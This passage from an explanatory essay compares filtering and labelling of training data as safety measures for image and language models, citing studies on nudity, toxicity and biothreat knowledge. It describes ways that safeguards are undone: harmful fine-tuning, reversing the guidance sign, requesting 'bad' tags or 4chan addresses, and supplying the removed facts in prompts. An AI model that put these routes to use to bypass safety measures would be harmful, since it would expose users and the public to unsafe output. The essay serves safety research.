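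Distillation can also make models less safe. Developers often distil a finished model by training a copy to produce pictures in a handful of denoising steps instead of several dozen. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, gave 1,000 sexually explicit prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and to its fast version, Turbo. The share of pictures with explicit nudity was 24.3 per cent for Large and 32.3 per cent for Turbo. For FLUX and a fast version they made of it, the shares were 25.6 and 32.8 per cent. Running the original FLUX with 16 steps instead of 50 also raised its rate, to 28.1 per cent. The study compared finished models and did not vary the training data, so it did not directly test filtering. Because the rates differed between versions, a developer should measure safety on the version it plans to release.

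The further training discussed so far involved no unsafe images and no bad intent. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model on sexual pictures can probably restore most of what the filter removed, as Creţu and colleagues did with their child filter. That person has to collect images and train the model, or only download the result if somebody else has already published it.

### Clean defaults

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of each model's pictures were unsafe, with no pattern across the seven models. The unfiltered model produced 9 unsafe pictures and the filtered one 12. Friedrich and colleagues regard a rate of about 1 per cent as classifier noise and conclude that unsafe training images don't affect ordinary users.

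The test is too small to support that conclusion. It would probably have missed a drop in the true rate of accidental nudity from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and at those rates a generator with millions of users would produce a great many such pictures. The harmless prompts may also have been clearer than what people really type. Schramowski and colleagues gave version 1.4 the ambiguous but non-adversarial prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. On average 35 per cent of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75 per cent did. Version 2.0 still showed the bias, but less strongly.

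Filtering therefore makes a model's default output safer, mainly when the prompt is ambiguous. Labels could do the same without discarding any images, if they are accurate and the software requests a safe rating by default. The model would then draw "japanese body" as it appears in images that a classifier or a human rated safe.

For a company that serves families, a safe default rating may be enough. Most people never change a default, and anyone who does has chosen to see the results.

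### Resistance to adversarial prompts

On the 9,000 adversarial prompts, removing the unsafe images from the original collection lowered the unsafe rate from 22.8 to 18.3 per cent, or by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues also report a larger reduction, about 35 per cent, but this compares the filtered model with one trained on data in which they had deliberately raised the share of unsafe images from its natural 1.2 per cent to 5 per cent.

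Filtering worked better on sexual content than on most other kinds. Pictures that LlavaGuard classed as nudity or sexual content made up 7.7 per cent of the unfiltered model's output and 5.1 per cent of the filtered model's, a reduction of about a third. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe training images, the largest group, but removing the unsafe images lowered the share of weapon pictures in the output by only 0.8 percentage points. The results for hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the training data. The researchers suggest that a network has to be trained on nudity to generate it well, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends mostly on context. A developer with limited time should therefore check the filter for sexual images first.

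The case for keeping unsafe images is that a model can steer away from what it knows. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing them entirely for this reason. Their method, safe latent diffusion, computes a third noise estimate at each step from a text $S$ that lists unwanted content such as "nudity" and "violence". Leaving out some refinements, the rule is

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_k,\varnothing) + g\Big[\epsilon_\theta(z_k,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k,\varnothing) - \mu\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_k,S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k,\varnothing)\big)\Big].$$

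The factor $\mu$ is zero in the parts of the latent where the prompt isn't leading towards unwanted content, so most harmless pictures change little. On the I2P prompts, the method's strongest setting cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 39 per cent to 9. The researchers estimated that most of the remaining 9 per cent were false alarms. This is a much larger reduction than any filter achieved in the tests above, and combining the method with filtered data worked better still.

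However, the protection lasts only as long as the program applies it. Schramowski and colleagues note that reversing the direction of the guidance, by giving $\mu$ a negative sign, would produce a model that makes mainly inappropriate pictures. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this, but a publisher of open weights can't.

Content ratings work the same way, since a user of open weights can choose any rating the network has learned. A company that runs the model on its own servers could fix the rating to safe, which might resist adversarial prompts about as well as filtering does. But a prompt for nudity would then conflict with a rating that almost never appeared with nudity in training, and the "guided" variants of Illustrious suggest that the network sometimes follows the prompt.

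With open weights, labelling unsafe images may even make adversarial prompts easier to write. Unsafe images made up 1.2 per cent of the unfiltered collection and 9.6 per cent of the most contaminated collection in the experiment. If the developer had labelled them, every image with the label "unsafe" would have been unsafe, so a user who asked for that label would get the behaviour of a model trained only on unsafe images. A labelled model would therefore probably make unsafe pictures more reliably on request than an unlabelled model trained on the same images.

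### Absence of the capability

Neither filtering nor labelling removes a model's ability to make unsafe images. Filtering comes closer because the network never learns from the removed images, so people who want to make such pictures have to supply their own training images or accept the worse pictures the network composes without them. Labelling withholds nothing, since the developer has trained the network to draw explicit pictures and told it which word they go with. Developers of open weights can't rely on labels if they consider a model that can draw both children and sexual content unacceptable, even if the default rating works perfectly.

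Editing a finished model is another option. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.4 so that, when the prompt mentions an unwanted concept $c$, the network aims for

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_k,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_k,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_k,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\eta$ sets the strength. The original model supplies its own knowledge of nudity as the thing to avoid, so the method needs no new images and only 1,000 steps. Pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, well below version 2.0's 417. Unlike safe latent diffusion, the change is in the weights, and no setting in the software turns it off.

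The edit also makes the model worse at drawing other subjects. At $\eta = 1$ it removed 83 per cent of the nudity, and an image classifier recognised other objects 7 per cent less often. At $\eta = 10$ it removed 92 per cent, and recognition fell by 34 per cent. Because the edit is itself fine-tuning, further fine-tuning can presumably reverse it. The method is less effective on fast models. When Ziv and Sharif applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 8.2 per cent of the pictures for their explicit prompts still showed nudity, compared with 15.0 per cent for the faster Turbo version.

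It is still unclear how filtering and labelling compare for image models, because none of the image-model studies discussed so far makes a controlled comparison between them. Friedrich and colleagues did not train a model with content labels, but adding one to their experiment would take fairly little work and compute. They have already annotated all 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard's verdicts, and one of their later training runs took about 20 hours on a machine with four GPUs.

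## Does the evidence carry over to language models?

Developers of language models face a similar choice with text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents that come mostly from the web, and some of those documents are abusive, full of private details or badly written. The developer can discard these documents before training, or keep them and put a tag such as "good" or "bad" in front of each passage in the training data. When the model is in use, the software then starts each reply with the "good" tag, much as a user of SDXL asks for a large original size.

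The formula relating the filtered distribution to the conditional one applies whether $x$ is an image or text, so a perfect language model trained with tags could also reproduce one trained on filtered data. Most experiments comparing real models cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests.

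### Filtering and tagging on the same text

The image studies leave open how filtering out unwanted content compares with labeling it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made that comparison for text. They trained models of 124 million parameters, small by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens each. The comparison covered three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal data such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code.

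For filtering, they dropped every document whose average rating fell below a threshold, then repeated the remaining documents until the filtered model had trained on as many tokens as the others. For tagging, which they call conditional training, they kept every document and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. If $x^1, \dots, x^n$ are the sentences of a document and $c^1, \dots, c^n$ their markers, the tagged model learns to maximise

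$$\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n),$$

so it predicts the markers as well as the words. To generate text, the program supplies "good" as the first marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the appendix to this work, adds that for toxicity and personal data the program also prevented the model from writing either marker itself.

Tagging worked best on toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's samples had an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the tagged model's 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering was the best or second-best method of reducing unwanted text on all three tasks, and beat tagging on code style. But filtering did more harm to general ability, which Korbak and colleagues estimated by how far each model's predictions diverged from those of a much stronger model, GPT-3 or its relative Codex. On personal data and code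 style, the filtered models diverged more than those trained by any other method.

This measure of ability isn't fully reliable. On a set of programming problems, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The measure may also be unfair to tagged models, because GPT-3's text contains no markers and tagged models have rarely seen text without them.

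Tagging could also mark single sentences, an advantage separate from keeping bad text. Suppose a forum post has 20 sentences, one an insult with a toxicity of 0.9 and the rest harmless at 0.01, for an average of about 0.05. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep the insult or discard the 19 harmless sentences, while tagging marks only the insult as bad. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked much better on sentences than on whole documents. A filter that removed single sentences might have reduced the difference between filtering and tagging, but it would have left holes in the text.

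They also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad replies, building on the most successful ones for ten rounds. Filtered and tagged models generally held up best. On toxicity and personal data, the tagged model's scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but every method's scores were still rising after the tenth round. The attacker could write prompts but not choose the marker, like someone using a model on a company's server, whereas anyone with the weights could start the text with "bad".

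The tags also worked better when they were present from the beginning. On personal data, a model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), and one trained with tags only in the second half scored 0.0018. Illustration models such as Illustrious were trained with content ratings only after their base model, SDXL, had already learned from other data. Ratings present from the first step might separate explicit and harmless pictures better.

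Google also used toxicity tags in training PaLM 2, a large general-purpose language model that Korbak and colleagues cite. Its developers tagged only a fraction of the pretraining text and reported good results.

### Web addresses as metadata

A toxicity tag is a judgement, like a punsafe score. The closest equivalent in text to SDXL's size label is the address of the site where a document appeared, which collections of web text usually record. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts this address in front of each document and trains the model to predict only the text that follows.

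A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. An ordinary model scored 55.7 per cent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. A third model, trained on the 70 per cent of a larger pool that a quality classifier rated best, scored 56.0. The researchers don't claim that addresses generally beat filtering, because the same classifier had already selected the whole pool and left less for a second pass to remove. Their result suggests that developers can use the two together. They trained only one model per setting, but improvements appeared at four model sizes and on three collections of text.

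To find out why the addresses helped, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The score stayed at 56.7 per cent, so the addresses only need to mark which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked almost as well, at 56.6 per cent, but writing them took about as much computing as training the model.

The labels caused trouble when they were missing. Most people won't put a web address in front of a question, and a model that has always seen one does badly without it:

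| Training text | Average score without an address |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 per cent |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 per cent |
| Addresses on a random 90 per cent of the text | 56.4 per cent |
| Addresses for the first 90 per cent of training, none after | 56.7 per cent |

The last row is the published method, which the researchers call conditioning then cooldown. Stable Diffusion's developers do something similar when they drop the caption for a tenth of the examples.

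Even then, training with labels can make a model worse at inferring things from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes models trained on artificial languages made from fixed grammar rules, with both the text and its labels controlled by the researchers. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. The problem is therefore most likely to affect users who type a few words without a label.

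The cooldown needs more care if the label marks unwanted content. A model that finishes training on untagged, unfiltered text learns that text without a tag is sometimes toxic. Illustrious had the same fault when its training program dropped the tags for provocative pictures. To avoid this, a developer could filter only the last tenth of the training text, which would discard about a tenth as many documents as filtering all of it.

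Gao and colleagues also used addresses to steer the finished model. With Wikipedia's address in front, the model's text was several times less toxic than without one. An invented address for each test, such as one for a quiz site, raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. The address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered the scores on the four tests where they tried it. Users of an open model can add any address, so they can use these labels, like content ratings, to steer the model in either direction.

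### What a toxicity filter takes away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the cost of filters on models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored web text with Perspective, a classifier of toxic comments, removed documents above various thresholds and trained a model on each remainder. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and to recognise toxic text. The table shows the change, in per cent, from a model trained on the whole collection, C4:

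| Documents removed | Text left | Answering questions | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98 per cent | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95 per cent | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86 per cent | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 76 per cent | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61 per cent | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92 per cent | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

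Strict filters made the models less toxic and slightly worse on every other measure in the table. The loosest filter removed the worst 2 per cent and didn't change how often the model produced toxic text. The remaining text that scored between 0.5 and 0.95 is evidently enough for a model to learn to produce toxic text. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *No Safe Dose*, where partial filtering brought disproportionately little benefit.

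Longpre and colleagues note that the models may answer questions worse because they had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality text that kept only 73 per cent of the collection improved question answering by 1.2 per cent, while the toxicity filter, which kept 76 per cent, made it 2 per cent worse. Toxic text seems to be useful more often than low-quality text. In another large collection, the books had much more profanity and sexual content than the average document but also higher predicted quality, so a developer who removes toxic documents will lose some good novels.

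The quality filters also made models produce 7 to 11 per cent more toxic text. Similarly, votes on image sites reflected sexual content as well as quality.

The loss in recognising toxic text matters in practice because companies use language models to moderate comments, and it persisted after fine-tuning on examples of the task. For such uses, Longpre and colleagues recommend removing the *least* toxic text from the training data. This gave the best recognition on every test they ran, but it also made the model more likely to write toxic text.

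### Keeping toxic text on purpose

A Harvard group went further and deliberately added toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model with a clear internal concept of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, which served as clean text, and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 points. They held the amount of clean text constant and trained each version twice.

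Their argument concerns how networks store concepts. To a first approximation, a concept is a direction in the space of a network's internal activations, and a network has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

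If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 0.3 units.

They first tested this on a toy network with only four dimensions for 12 artificial concepts. Even the best possible arrangement leaves an average entanglement of 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, it was much more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell sharply as they added examples. Filtering out toxic text makes toxicity rare in the same way.

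The larger models fitted the pattern. Simple classifiers recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when using the activations of the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan posts than when using those of the model trained only on clean text. The difference is small but very unlikely to be chance. Without steering, the models' output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data grew. But when Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting 30 of their components away from toxicity during generation, toxicity first fell and then rose as that share grew. They consider 25 per cent excessive and don't recommend it.

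They also report a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than several rival methods, including one that writes a toxicity score beside each training text. The comparison with that method is between keeping bad text with a label and keeping it without one.

Schramowski and colleagues defended keeping unsafe pictures on similar grounds. Both approaches depend on steering software, and without it the 4chan model is just more toxic.

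### Teaching a model to refuse

Post-training complicates the comparison, because it can hide differences between models that pretraining created. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and rated the harmfulness of their web text from 0 to 5. After ordinary safety training, nearly all of their models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and measured the share of harmful requests that still succeeded:

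| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeed after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8 per cent |
| Only text rated 0, the safest | 43.8 per cent |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6 per cent |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse requests based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1 per cent |
| The same, plus moral lessons drawn from the harmful text | 20.0 per cent |

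The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A 5-point gap between two models isn't strong evidence for that, but the later rows, which each add text about harmful subjects, also support it.

The filter in the second row was also so strict that it removed everything with any hint of harm. The third row restores most of this material in rewritten form. In one example, a language model turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Rewriting text this way is like recaptioning an image, except that the developer changes the content itself.

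The researchers then had the program insert a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5 per cent of each passage's length. During generation, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, estimates how likely the model is to produce the marker next, and discards the half where the marker is most likely. After the mathematics training, about 8 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers had added tags in pretraining, compared with about 30 per cent when they had added them only in post-training. Korbak and colleagues also found that tags work much less well when added late.

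These figures don't compare filtering with tagging alone, because the tagged model also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, and the filtered model had none of them. A direct comparison would add only tags to the original web text. The search is also software, which home users can replace with ordinary generation.

The rewritten texts and refusals belong to a third approach, which adds good examples instead of removing or labelling bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another case, in which developers insert synthetic documents into the ordinary training mix. This doesn't seem to need a special filter, and it appears to reduce general ability only marginally. Developers call lost ability and extra work the safety tax, and are more likely to adopt a method when the tax is low. Tagging keeps the tax low because it discards no data, but someone still has to run a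 classifier over the whole collection.

### Removing facts

Filtering has had its clearest success with specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep a language model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and removed documents in one or two steps:

1. A program looked for words on a list of technical terms. It let documents with fewer than two such words through, which was about 92 per cent of them.
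2. In the milder version, a small classifier then read the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded everything that the word list had caught.

The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models as someone with the weights could, by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles also undid one of those safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models.

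The child filter that Creţu and colleagues tested on image models was much easier to defeat than the language models' protection. But that protection still falls well short of the group's standard, which is that adapting a model should take about as many resources as training one. The attack on the language models used less than a thousandth of the tokens in their original training and took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. EleutherAI says that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more.

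The attacker's main obstacle may be finding the text. The attack used 24,453 specialised documents, and making that set and its test questions cost over 200,000 dollars. Someone who wants to teach an image model to draw nudes can find plenty of suitable pictures for free.

Filtering also can't stop a language model from using information in its prompt. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it almost as well as the unfiltered model. This can be useful for a company that keeps its weights private, because it could let trusted users' prompts draw on a database of sensitive papers and deny that database to everyone else. The company would then have the selective access that a content rating is meant to provide, without storing the sensitive knowledge in the weights. A publisher of open weights, however, can't control what users put in the prompt. Adding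 a post-training method that scrambles the model's handling of harmful text blocked such answers, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

EleutherAI had to reconcile this success with two studies in which keeping harmful text made models safer. It tested Maini and colleagues' filtered models and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suggests that the difference lies in what the filter removes. Precise facts appear in few documents, and a model can't infer them from other text. A tendency, such as insulting people or complying with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost any text. On this view, developers should filter out dangerous facts and use other methods for bad behaviour. EleutherAI offers this as a hypothesis, and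 the experiments behind it differ in model size, filters and attacks.

### Four points of comparison

Exact metadata seem to work in both fields. In the SDXL paper, ImageNet models trained with small images included did better with size labels than without them, and web addresses helped language models in a similar way. Neither kind of label requires anyone to judge the content. Labels that do require judgment carry their classifier's errors into both kinds of model. Perspective flags some neutral text as toxic, for example, and LAION's classifier flags ordinary portraits of women as unsafe. Text has the advantage that a developer can tag a single sentence or line, while an image's content rating usually covers the whole picture.

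Damage is easier to see in pictures than in text. Anyone can spot a third arm, so users noticed the trouble with people in Stable Diffusion 2.0 almost immediately. A language model that has lost 2 per cent of its ability to answer questions still writes fluent sentences, and the loss shows up only in careful tests. EleutherAI warns that its filters may have affected its models in ways that standard tests miss. Unsafe behaviour can also go unnoticed, as it did in the experiment by Maini and colleagues until the mathematics training exposed it. Tags make this worse, because a tester who always starts with "good" never sees what the model does after "bad". An image developer can check what the model does with an unwanted tag in minutes, by requesting an explicit rating and looking at the result.

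Nude pictures teach an image generator how bodies fit together, which it needs for drawing people in clothes. Toxic text also teaches a language model useful things, including what toxicity is. But a language model has to read as well as write, while an image generator only has to draw. The language model may have to recognise an insult in order to moderate a forum, discuss a racist pamphlet in a history lesson, or notice that a request is harmful. Developers therefore have a reason to keep toxic text that doesn't directly apply to pictures. The closest equivalent is keeping nude pictures so that the generator can be steered away from nudity, which matters only if the developer uses steering.

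Models can also rebuild some things from safe parts, as the filtered image model of Friedrich and colleagues apparently did with violent and humiliating scenes. Filtering worked better on nudity, which fits EleutherAI's distinction fairly well. Humiliation depends on context, as a rude tone does, while the anatomy of a nude body is more like a fact, because it has to appear somewhere in the training data. But anatomy is much simpler than a laboratory method, and images of clothed people, statues and swimwear already show most of it. Nudity probably falls between facts and context-dependent traits, which would explain why filtering only partly reduces it and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

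### How good a guide are pictures?

One reason to use image models as a test case for language models is that the two fail in similar ways. In both, strict filtering makes models somewhat less capable, while filtering out only the worst material does little for safety. Both misbehave when a label they were trained with is missing, and both became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless material. Different teams found these patterns independently, so the patterns probably come from how neural networks learn from mixed data and not from anything particular to images.

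Image models are also cheap to study, as the runs by Friedrich and colleagues show, and ordinary people can judge the results by eye. Researchers could first test how a label's error rate, timing or absence affects an image model, then repeat the most interesting cases on text.

Sceptics can answer that the best-known image case, Stable Diffusion 2.0, is weak evidence against filtering the training data of language models, because it is a single release in which several things changed at once. Longpre and colleagues varied only the filter in their text experiments and measured the result. Direct experiments on text are better evidence than any analogy with images, even though the largest models in them, at about 8 billion parameters, are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

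Post-training is another reason for doubt. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the studies by Maini and Li and their colleagues suggest that this can work better if the model has already been trained on bad text. None of the image experiments in this comparison trained a generator to recognise and decline harmful requests, so they can't show whether removing unsafe pictures would make such training harder.

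The risks also differ. With an image model, the harm is usually the picture itself, which the model can often assemble from parts. With a language model, the most serious worry is often a set of facts that someone could use elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests that filtering out those facts gives real but limited protection, even when the weights are public. Filtering specialised knowledge from an open language model can therefore be worthwhile, even though a short round of fine-tuning undoes filtering in an open image model.

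Evidence from image generators carries over to language models better for labels than for filters. The faults seen in illustration models, such as missing tags and tags that carry unintended traits, depend very little on whether a model produces images or text, so a developer who plans to tag toxic text could learn from them before training. To judge how much a model loses from filtering and how long the protection lasts, the developer would do better to start from experiments on text, and to ask first whether the filter is meant to remove knowledge or behaviour.
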